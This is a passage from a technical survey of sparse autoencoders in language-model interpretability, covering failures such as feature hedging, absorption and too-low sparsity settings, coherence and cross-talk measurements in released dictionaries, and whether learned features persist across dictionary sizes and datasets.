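The tilt is zero only if dogs never appear. For p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the tilt is about 17 degrees and lowers the error from 0.100 to 0.070. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this failure *hedging* in *Feature Hedging*. It is milder than merging because the column still mainly represents one feature, though it includes part of another that has no column.

In one experiment, researchers trained one-column sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second appeared with the first and how often it appeared alone.

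| Second feature's frequency with / without the first | Direction of the learned column |
|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | the first feature's |
| 20% / 0% | tilted towards the second |
| 20% / 10% | tilted towards the second under a weak ℓ1 penalty, correct under a stronger one |
| 10% / 20% | tilted away from the second, whatever the penalty |

In the second row, the component along the second feature was about a quarter as large as the main one, and the formula above predicts 0.24. A stronger penalty helps in the third row because the tilt makes the column activate on more inputs, which the penalty discourages. Tilting away from a feature never makes the column activate on more inputs, so the penalty doesn't prevent it. When the features were independent, the column was correct, but the decoder's offset was wrong because the offset had learned the second feature's direction.

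To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 columns to trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and continued training, alongside copies without the extra columns. If an old column had included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once the feature has its own column. They measured how far the old columns moved within the space spanned by the new ones, then subtracted the same measurement for random directions. The movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 columns or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536. When one new column came to represent stylesheet links in web pages, the old column for the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use, lost the largest component to it. The measure may also include other changes, since adding columns can cause splitting as well as correct hedging.

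### Too few active features

A dictionary with enough columns can have the same problem if the SAE isn't allowed to activate enough of them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features were randomly correlated, and an average of 11 were active per input. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active columns per input over a batch rather than the number on each input.

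With k = 11, the SAE learned every direction correctly. With k = 18, some columns were mixtures but many were correct. With k = 5, every column was a mixture, yet the SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary restricted to five active features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and at k = 5 the SAE would wrongly rank above the true dictionary.

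The mixing occurred even when an SAE started at the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this in a smaller test with five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active at once. They set k to 1.8, just below that average. The columns for the other four features tilted towards the first feature when their correlation with it was positive, tilted away when it was negative, and did not tilt when it was zero.

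They also proved that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when some inputs have more than k active features. Suppose the SAE selects feature i on some of these inputs but has to leave out feature j. Tilting column i towards feature j by a small amount ε lowers the squared error on each such input by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. On all other inputs the tilt adds only terms of order ε², so a small enough tilt lowers the total error.

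The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments, because it predicts a tilt towards the omitted feature even when the two features are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The mismatch probably arises because the theorem leaves out the decoder's offset. An offset can supply the omitted feature's average contribution, so only the part that depends on correlation tilts the columns.

The worked example has the same structure as "animal" and "dog", with p = q = 0.4 and k = 1. Tilting the parent's column while the other stays at Q lowers the error from 0.4 to 0.154. If both columns can move, {P, C} reduces the error to zero, so the best solution is complete absorption.

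### Independent features that interfere

Training can go wrong even if features appear together only by chance. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed SAEs on independent features, with no offsets, no sparsity penalty and an encoder that uses the dictionary's directions as probes. For the case where the true directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, they derived a closed-form solution in which the true directions, with any spare columns set to zero, minimise the reconstruction error.

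An SAE can return the wrong code even when its feature directions are correct. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. Cui and colleagues call this *feature shrinking*. If the three directions are instead 120 degrees apart, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0, which they call *feature vanishing*. Their recovery guarantee covers extremely sparse features whose directions have no positive inner products with one another. It avoids both problems because, at that sparsity, nearly every input with any active feature has only one.

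The closed form holds for opposite pairs because their reconstruction is exact. It fails for the triangle if the SAE has a fourth column. Four columns along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reproduce every point in the plane exactly, while the true triangle leaves a squared error of 0.03 in the vanishing example. Without a sparsity penalty, the directions with the lowest loss therefore match at most one of the three features.

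The same construction contradicts their claim that the solution is unique at extreme sparsity. If the true features point along those four directions, rotating all four columns by 45 degrees also gives zero error, but each feature then needs two active columns. Limiting the code to one active column would rule out the rotated version.

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves a more favourable result, that the best solutions recover the features correctly under conditions on sparsity, width and activation function. The two-feature example is consistent with this when features rarely share an input, because the reduction in ℓ1 penalty from the combined direction is 0.59q, which goes to zero as the two features stop appearing together.

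### What the remedies fix

Cui and colleagues give less weight to errors in activation entries that mix more features, taking higher variance as a sign that an entry mixes fewer. On artificial data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, this made the codes more accurate when many features were active. On Pythia-160M, it raised the average score for how well a language model could describe the learned features by 3.8 percentage points. But reweighting cannot prevent absorption, because the dictionary {P, C} has no error in any entry and therefore no weighted error.

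A Matryoshka SAE nests its dictionaries, so the inner group of columns must reconstruct activations alone. If the "animal" column is in the inner group and the "dog" column is outside it, the inner group would have a large error whenever the "animal" column did not fire on dogs, so training no longer favors absorption. But the inner group is itself a narrow SAE, and it hedges. Chanin and colleagues balanced absorption against hedging by changing the weight of the inner group's loss. In a test with one parent feature and three child features, the two effects nearly cancelled at a weight of 0.25, and the SAE learned an almost perfect representation.

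On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five nested groups and gave each group's loss 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group's. This weighting outperformed both a standard SAE and an unweighted Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks, though higher weights scored better on one benchmark. The right balance depends on how often the features occur, and they show that one weight cannot always suit every family of features.

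In the 50-feature test, an SAE trained with the true k of 11 learned the true dictionary. An SAE whose k was lowered from 20 to 11 during training also learned the correct features, but one whose k was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. JumpReLU, another SAE design, which learns a separate activation threshold for each column, settled near 11 active features over a wide range of penalty weights.

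A correct k doesn't compensate for having too few columns. With 25 columns for the 50 features, the columns still contained parts of the rarer features even at the best k, which was about 7.6. A correct k also doesn't resolve a strict hierarchy, where {P, Q} and {P, C} tie at k = 2.

When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a column for each of their two correlated features, it learned both directions correctly. A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging, but it makes absorption and splitting worse because spare columns can represent combinations of features.

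In the tree experiment with low overlap, the matching pursuit SAE avoided absorption through its bias towards perpendicular levels.

### Why learned overlaps are unreliable evidence

A researcher checking a coherence condition on a language model can measure only the overlaps between learned columns, not those between the true features. In the absorption and splitting examples, perpendicular features became columns with overlaps of 0.71 and 0.5. The true directions would satisfy the condition for any k, but an overlap of 0.71 guarantees recovery only for k = 1. Merging can have the opposite effect, because two features with a cosine of 0.9 can become one column in a dictionary that satisfies the condition.

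Hedging can increase or decrease the overlap between two columns. If two perpendicular columns each take on a component of 0.3 along the same missing feature, their overlap becomes 0.09. If the true directions instead have an inner product of 0.1 and the two components have opposite signs, the learned overlap is about 0.001.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this connection to choose k. In their artificial data, the average overlap between columns was lowest at the true k, and it remained lowest near the true k when they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions. For SAEs with 32,768 columns on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average overlap rose sharply once k fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few learned features were also most accurate near that point. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have a k below 100.

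They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out a k that is clearly too low, because on some layers the overlap is almost flat over a wide range. Their proof that mixing raises the overlap assumes that the true features are perpendicular. If co-occurring features such as "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions in the network, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

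Finding no relationship between columns can be equally misleading. Dorrell checked every pair among 3,700 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found none that violated the optimality condition on the kind of text used for training. The same SAE violated it on French Wikipedia and on computer code, often because one feature was active only when another was. A well-optimised ℓ1 dictionary cannot contain such a pair on its own training data unless the two features are perfectly aligned. Finding none is therefore no evidence that the network lacks parent and child features, and the learned columns can't show the angle between those features in the network.

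## Whether language model representations meet the assumptions

The recovery guarantees all concern a true dictionary, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers can therefore test the conditions only on the dictionary columns and codes that an SAE learns, and absorption, merging and hedging distort these.

The size of the SAE alone can change how much features appear to overlap. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on vectors from embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They compared 22 columns that identified word beginnings such as "ap" and "ad". The median cosine between these columns was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 columns and 0.008 in one with 131,072. Both SAEs were trained on the same embedding model, so at least one of these medians must be wrong for the model's own directions.

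Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing a learned dictionary with a random one of the same shape, or with one learned from an untrained network. They can also study small networks whose features they chose themselves.

### How many features are active

The researcher sets how many features a TopK SAE activates, so its codes don't measure the model's sparsity. Researchers often choose a k of 50 or 64, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used their overlap test to estimate that k should be about 200 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

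Peng and colleagues found another sign that k can be too low in their embedding SAEs. With 2,048 columns and k = 32, the column for words starting with "a" detected only 24% of the words starting with "ab", 34% of those with "ap" and 39% of those with "as". With 131,072 columns and k = 128, the corresponding column detected at least 93% of each group. The higher k seems to explain the improvement better than the larger dictionary does, because the dip in detection at middle dictionary sizes disappeared when they also trained the smaller SAEs with k = 128. At lower k, the smaller SAEs had probably mixed the parent feature into its children because they could activate too few columns.

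Recovery could still be possible with 200 active features. For a random dictionary with 32,768 directions, the typical-case formula for basis pursuit then gives a required activation width of about 1,360, and Gemma-2-2B's activations have a width of 2,304. The corresponding estimate for OMP is about 4,160, so the choice of method would matter.

Some learned features are also active on a large share of tokens. Mendoza-Smith trained SAEs with 4,096 columns and k = 64 on Pythia-70M, so the average column was active on about 1.6% of tokens. In one of these SAEs, 20 columns had activation patterns close to those of columns in a standard SAE, and the median column in this group was active on 32.5% of tokens. In four other SAEs the same median was 2.5 to 3.2%, so this is weak evidence about how common such dense columns are. A few dense features do little harm to code recovery, because the theorems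 limit how many features share an input, not how often each feature appears. They matter more for dictionary recovery, which needs some inputs without the feature for each feature in the dictionary.

### Cross-talk in 40 released dictionaries

The widest measurement of overlap is in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), which analyses 40 published matrices. Of these, 24 are SAE decoders and 16 come from inside the language model LFM2.5-350M, although one passage of the paper describes all 40 as sparse autoencoders. Each layer of that model has a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and a matrix that adds the neurons' output to the *residual stream*, the running vector that all the layers share. Each neuron's column in this matrix is the direction it writes to.

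Borobia and colleagues asked how well the best possible linear readout could do. Take any readout that returns exactly 1 when feature i alone is active at strength 1. Every other feature, when active at strength 1, adds some cross-talk to this reading. The smallest possible sum of the squared cross-talk is

1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ = Dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹Dᵢ.

The number hᵢ is the *leverage* of feature i. In the triangle, every leverage is 2/3, and each feature's squared cross-talk sums to 0.5 because the two other features contribute 0.5² each. The leverages in any dictionary that spans the space add up to d, so the average squared cross-talk is lowest when every leverage equals d/n. That minimum is the square of the Welch bound. Borobia and colleagues reported each dictionary's average squared cross-talk as a multiple of this minimum.

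Random dictionaries come very close to the floor. Seven random controls had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 released matrices were further from the floor than the random control of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The lowest ratio among the MLP matrices was 1.0083. The table gives the SAE results and the largest k that coherence could guarantee for any dictionary of the same shape.

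| SAEs | Width | Columns | k in use | Largest k coherence could guarantee | Cross-talk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 layers | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 | 23 | 1.0055–1.1849 |
| Qwen3-8B, 3 layers | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 | 33 | 1.0178–1.2018 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4 layers | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 | 23 | 1.0306–1.1704 |
| Pythia-160M, 3 sizes | 768 | 4,084–65,536 | 64 | 14–15 | 1.0674–1.0749 |
| SmolLM2-135M, 10 layers | 576 | 36,864 | 64 | 12 | 1.0105–1.1351 |
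| SmolLM2-135M, untrained, 10 layers | 576 | 36,864 | 64 | 12 | 1.0038–1.0065 |

None of these SAEs could have met the coherence condition at the k in use, however training had arranged the columns.

The excess over the floor is small on average. In the worst case, layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, the typical cross-talk from one active feature is 0.0166, compared with 0.0151 at the floor. If 50 features are active at strength 1 and their contributions have random signs, the typical interference is 0.117 instead of 0.107. This difference would hardly affect a reading of a feature at strength 1.

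The ratio also can't replace mutual coherence, because a ratio near 1 doesn't rule out the close pairs of features that most weaken the theorems' guarantees. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that contains several copies of the same set of perpendicular directions. All its leverages are equal, so its ratio is exactly 1, but its coherence is also 1, its spark is 2, and no method can tell a feature from its copies.

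The two SmolLM2 rows give the best clue to where the excess comes from. EleutherAI, a research group, trained SAEs by the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy of it. The trained model's SAEs had the higher ratio in all ten layers, so fitting an SAE does not by itself produce the excess. Something about the trained model produces it, but not necessarily uneven feature directions. If training gives a model more features that occur together or inside one another, those features could tilt the SAE's columns even if the model's own directions were evenly spread. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and columns that never activate still affect the leverage of all the others.

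### Where linear readout must fail

Leverage also limits how many features can be active before some linear reading is certain to fail. Suppose features are either absent or active at strength 1. If feature i has low leverage, the other columns can imitate it cheaply. The weights on the other columns that reproduce Dᵢ with the smallest sum of squares have a sum of squares of hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). Their absolute values then add up to at most

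√((n − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)).

If this total is at most s − 1 and hᵢ is at most 1/2, some mixture of inputs with feature i has the same average activation as some mixture of inputs without it, where each input has at most s active features. A linear readout of an average activation equals the average of the individual readouts, so both mixtures have the same average readout. Therefore, no fixed cutoff on a linear readout can separate every input with the feature from every input without it.

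For 4,084 directions in 768 dimensions with equal leverages, this happens once 32 features can be active. If one column has half the average leverage, it happens at 22. Borobia and colleagues found that all 40 released matrices reached this point 4 to 40 active features earlier than random dictionaries of the same shape. The released matrices' thresholds ranged from 13 to 45. The SAEs use k = 50 or 64, so each has at least one feature that no fixed linear cutoff can identify in all the combinations its k allows.

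This applies to the worst feature and the worst combinations, which may never occur in text. It also doesn't cover OMP, basis pursuit or a TopK encoder, whose cutoff changes from input to input. But it rules out a uniform guarantee for the simplest use of these dictionaries, reading a feature with one inner product and a threshold.

The two certificates that Mendoza-Smith's trained SAEs failed apply when each direction has only r nonzero entries. Let ε(s) be the share of entries lost to collisions in the worst group of up to s directions, and let β, which is at least 1, measure how unevenly the directions spread their weight. The certificates require

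2β²ε(2k) < 1 for unique codes, and β²(2k + 1)ε(k + 1) < 1 for OMP.

Many of these SAEs fail because the layer has too few positions. With r = 50 and k = 64, a group of 128 directions needs 6,400 positions in a layer that has 512, so ε is at least 0.92 and the uniqueness certificate fails regardless of training. With r = 7, the group needs fewer positions, but the groups of 64 columns that were active together on real text typically lost 36% of their entries to collisions, which makes the left-hand side for OMP at least 46.

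Miller and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs with a penalty on overlap, then fixed each dictionary and adapted the language model, Gemma 2 2B, to it. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not change significantly with the strength of the penalty. A model can evidently work with directions that overlap less than those an SAE finds by default. Because the researchers retrained the model too, the result doesn't show how the original model arranged its features.

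Small networks avoid the circularity because the researcher chooses the features. Borobia and colleagues trained networks to compute twice as many sparse features as they had dimensions. When the training loss was the fourth power of the error, a linear cutoff could identify every feature with up to 10 active at width 400, compared with 8 for random directions. When the loss was the squared error, the cutoff failed for at least one feature as soon as two were active. In these networks, some features had much shorter directions than others, which in the notation used here means much weaker strengths. Training can thus make features easier or much harder to read than random directions would, depending on the loss, though none of these networks processed language.

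### A theorem with an unspecified constant

Some researchers have justified an SAE on a language model by assuming the coherence condition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained an SAE with 2,048 columns on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took activations from the end of each step in its written reasoning and looked for directions that correspond to behaviours such as checking earlier work. Their theorem states that, with unlimited data, every local optimum of the training loss recovers the true dictionary if

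k < c/μ for a universal constant c,

the noise is bounded, and every active feature has at least some minimum strength.

Checking the condition requires a value for c. With k = 40 and μ = 0.5, the condition holds if c = 21 but fails if c = 1/2, roughly the constant in the classical coherence theorem.

The theorem would fail even if c were known, because the absorption of "animal" into "dog" is a counterexample if most texts activate neither feature. The true directions are perpendicular, so μ is 0 and the condition holds for every positive c. But Zhang and colleagues' loss penalises each active column, which favours the wrong dictionary. The theorem places no condition on which features occur together, and no limit on coherence can replace one.

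Their experiments do not depend on the theorem. They averaged several columns that were active during self-checking and removed that direction from the model's activations. The model then checked its work less often. This is good evidence that the averaged direction affects the behaviour, though it doesn't show that any single column is a feature of the model.

### Features that are not single directions

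*From Flat to Hierarchical* collects several findings that don't fit a dictionary of independent single directions. Csordás and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to copy sequences, and it stored the items at different scales instead of in different directions, so no linear readout can extract them. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes more than one dimension. Park and colleagues found that the members of a category tend to form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle or tetrahedron.

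The equation x = Dz can still hold when representations form a circle. Four directions along the positive and negative axes of a plane reproduce every point on a circle using at most two active features and no negative strengths. Peng and colleagues show more generally that correlated strengths are enough to produce curved shapes. They also show that small sets of learned columns can reproduce the curves that dates and colours form in an embedding model.

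But a circle does undermine uniqueness, because rotating the four directions by any angle gives another dictionary that fits just as well. If an SAE uses one column per point, seven columns can represent the seven days exactly, but neighbouring columns have a cosine of 0.62, and the coherence bound guarantees recovery only for k = 1. A quantity that varies continuously around a circle, such as hue, needs more columns. Even with 32 columns, a point halfway between two of them has an error of 10% of its length, and neighbouring columns have a cosine of 0.98. An SAE could keep lowering its error by adding columns without ever reaching a correct set. Block methods avoid this problem if the blocks are known.

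Polytopes are less of a problem. If the members of a category are represented by the corners of a triangle or tetrahedron centred on zero, their directions sum to zero and so are linearly dependent. But as long as each text activates only one member of the category, this dependence never causes two codes that actually occur to produce the same activation.

Hierarchies are a more general difficulty because they seem to be widespread. In one SAE with 131,072 columns, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one column behaved as the parent of another, such as "Food" and "Potatoes", or "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". They identified the pairs from correlations between the columns' activity, so some children may occasionally appear without their parents. If a child never appears without its parent, the pair violates the richness assumption of Nelson and colleagues and the similar condition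 of Garfinkle and Hillar. The pairs are between learned columns, but it is hard to see how a model could represent food and potatoes without a relation like this.

### Neurons as an alternative dictionary

Recent work on individual neurons suggests that researchers may have been solving a harder problem than necessary. Cammarata estimated in October 2026 that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Shone and Dunlap published supporting measurements the following month.

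A dictionary can fail the general conditions even though its features are easy to recover. In an extreme case, each sign of each neuron would be a feature, and the dictionary would consist of perpendicular axes and their opposites. Because each direction has an exact opposite, the coherence would be 1 and the spark would be 2, so the dictionary would fail every certificate in this field. But a neuron can't be positive and negative at the same time, so a ReLU on each side would separate the features perfectly.

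Sparse recovery is still needed in some cases despite the neuron results. Many neurons may share the same main function, in which case the concept still corresponds to a direction across several neurons. A neuron with one main function may also be active often. Neurons are perpendicular only inside their own block. When the 4,608 neurons in each block of LFM2.5-350M write to the residual stream, they share 1,024 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Borobia and colleagues measured these directions and found more cross-talk than among random ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the neurons directly if they want to know what an MLP contributed, but not if they are studying the residual stream itself, which also contains the output of attention layers and all earlier blocks.

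### How much of the activation remains unexplained

The assumption of small error is the easiest to test, and current SAEs are far from meeting it. On Pythia-70M, with 4,096 columns and k = 64, Mendoza-Smith's standard SAE had an average error of 34% of the activation's length. Replacing its encoder with OMP lowered this to 27%. The encoder therefore accounted for at least 38% of the squared error, and the rest remained even with a better solver.

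If the 64 active features contribute equally along nearly perpendicular directions, each accounts for about 12.5% of the activation's length. The error is then more than twice as long as any one feature's contribution, so it could hide several missing or misidentified features. Even in favourable cases with k = 40, the guarantee for exact support allows an error of at most about 3%, and the guarantee for agreement between runs allows at most about 0.7%.

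Activations could still be sparse sums despite this error, which could also come from more than 64 active features, wrong columns, or wrong selections by OMP. This SAE was also trained on only 200,000 tokens, and longer training would probably help. The noiseless theorems require codes that explain the activations exactly, and the measurement shows that these codes do not. The remainder may not be noise. If it contains structured information, such as the curved or scale-based representations above, it can push the codes in a consistent direction on related texts instead of averaging out.

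### Features that persist across sizes and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested the assumptions together by checking predictions that follow if they all hold. Their recovery principle implies that larger SAEs should keep the common features of smaller ones, and that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both. They trained SAEs on about 90 million texts, using an embedding model from Google's Gemini family and another, Nemotron, with widths of 3,072 and 4,096. They counted two columns as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7.

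About 70% of the columns in the SAEs with 4,096 columns had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 columns. The share was lower for other sizes. For Gemini, Peng and colleagues also repeated training with a different *seed*, the number that fixes the random starting point and the order of the data.

| Columns | k | Persist in all larger SAEs, Gemini | Persist in all larger SAEs, Nemotron | Match in a second run of the same size, Gemini |
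|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

Part of the result depends on k. When the 4,096-column SAEs used k = 128, the same value as the largest SAEs, persistence fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

For the test across datasets, they trained SAEs with 16,384 columns on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the columns matched in each pair of collections, while principal components matched in at most 15% of cases and typically in about 1%. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because when many components explain nearly the same amount of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely. Individual components are then unstable even if the space they span is stable. One of the five collections also contained the other four, so some of the matches are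 less surprising.

The agreement between the two embedding models is harder to dismiss because the models come from different developers. In their largest SAEs, about 11,000 of the 131,072 features, or only 8%, had a counterpart in the other model with an activity correlation of at least 0.7.

These results seem to conflict with earlier reports of instability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two SAEs with about 131,000 columns on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features when they differed only in their random seed. Mendoza-Smith compared the activity of columns in two SAEs on Pythia-70M, instead of their directions. The overlap between two columns was the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was active. For 68% of the columns in one SAE,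 no column in the other had an overlap of at least 10%.

Differences in dictionary size and feature frequency account for most of the conflict. In the table, agreement between seeds falls from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionary grows, and the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared were larger still. Common features were also much more likely to persist. In the SAEs with 16,384 columns or more, a randomly chosen persistent column was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92% of the time. So different SAEs tend to learn the same common features but different rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts, though we would expect the same of any learning method given too few examples of rare features. The uniqueness theorems imply agreement on every column, and no test on a language model has come close to that.

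The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but it is a loose test of correctness. Two columns that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other, so a column can persist in every larger SAE even if its matches there point in different directions. In the absorption example, the wrong column halfway between "animal" and "dog" has a cosine of 0.71 with both true directions and would count as a match for either. Peng and colleagues report a real case of mixing, in which one column of a 4,096-column SAE responded both to mathematical transformations and to the robots of the *Transformers* films. The largest SAE had separate columns for these subjects.

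If almost no columns had survived a change of size or data, that could have refuted the theory, because either the embeddings would have no fixed set of features or SAEs would be failing to find them. The results make it unlikely that common columns are accidents of one training run. But persistence, like agreement between runs, cannot show that the columns are the model's true features, or that the features come from the model and not from the texts. Frequent topics and phrases could produce stable columns in almost any representation. Training an SAE on an untrained copy of the model, the control that Borobia and colleagues used for cross-talk, would help to separate these explanations. Tests on the internal activations of text-generating models would also help, because an embedding of a whole text may be organised quite differently from an activation at a single token.
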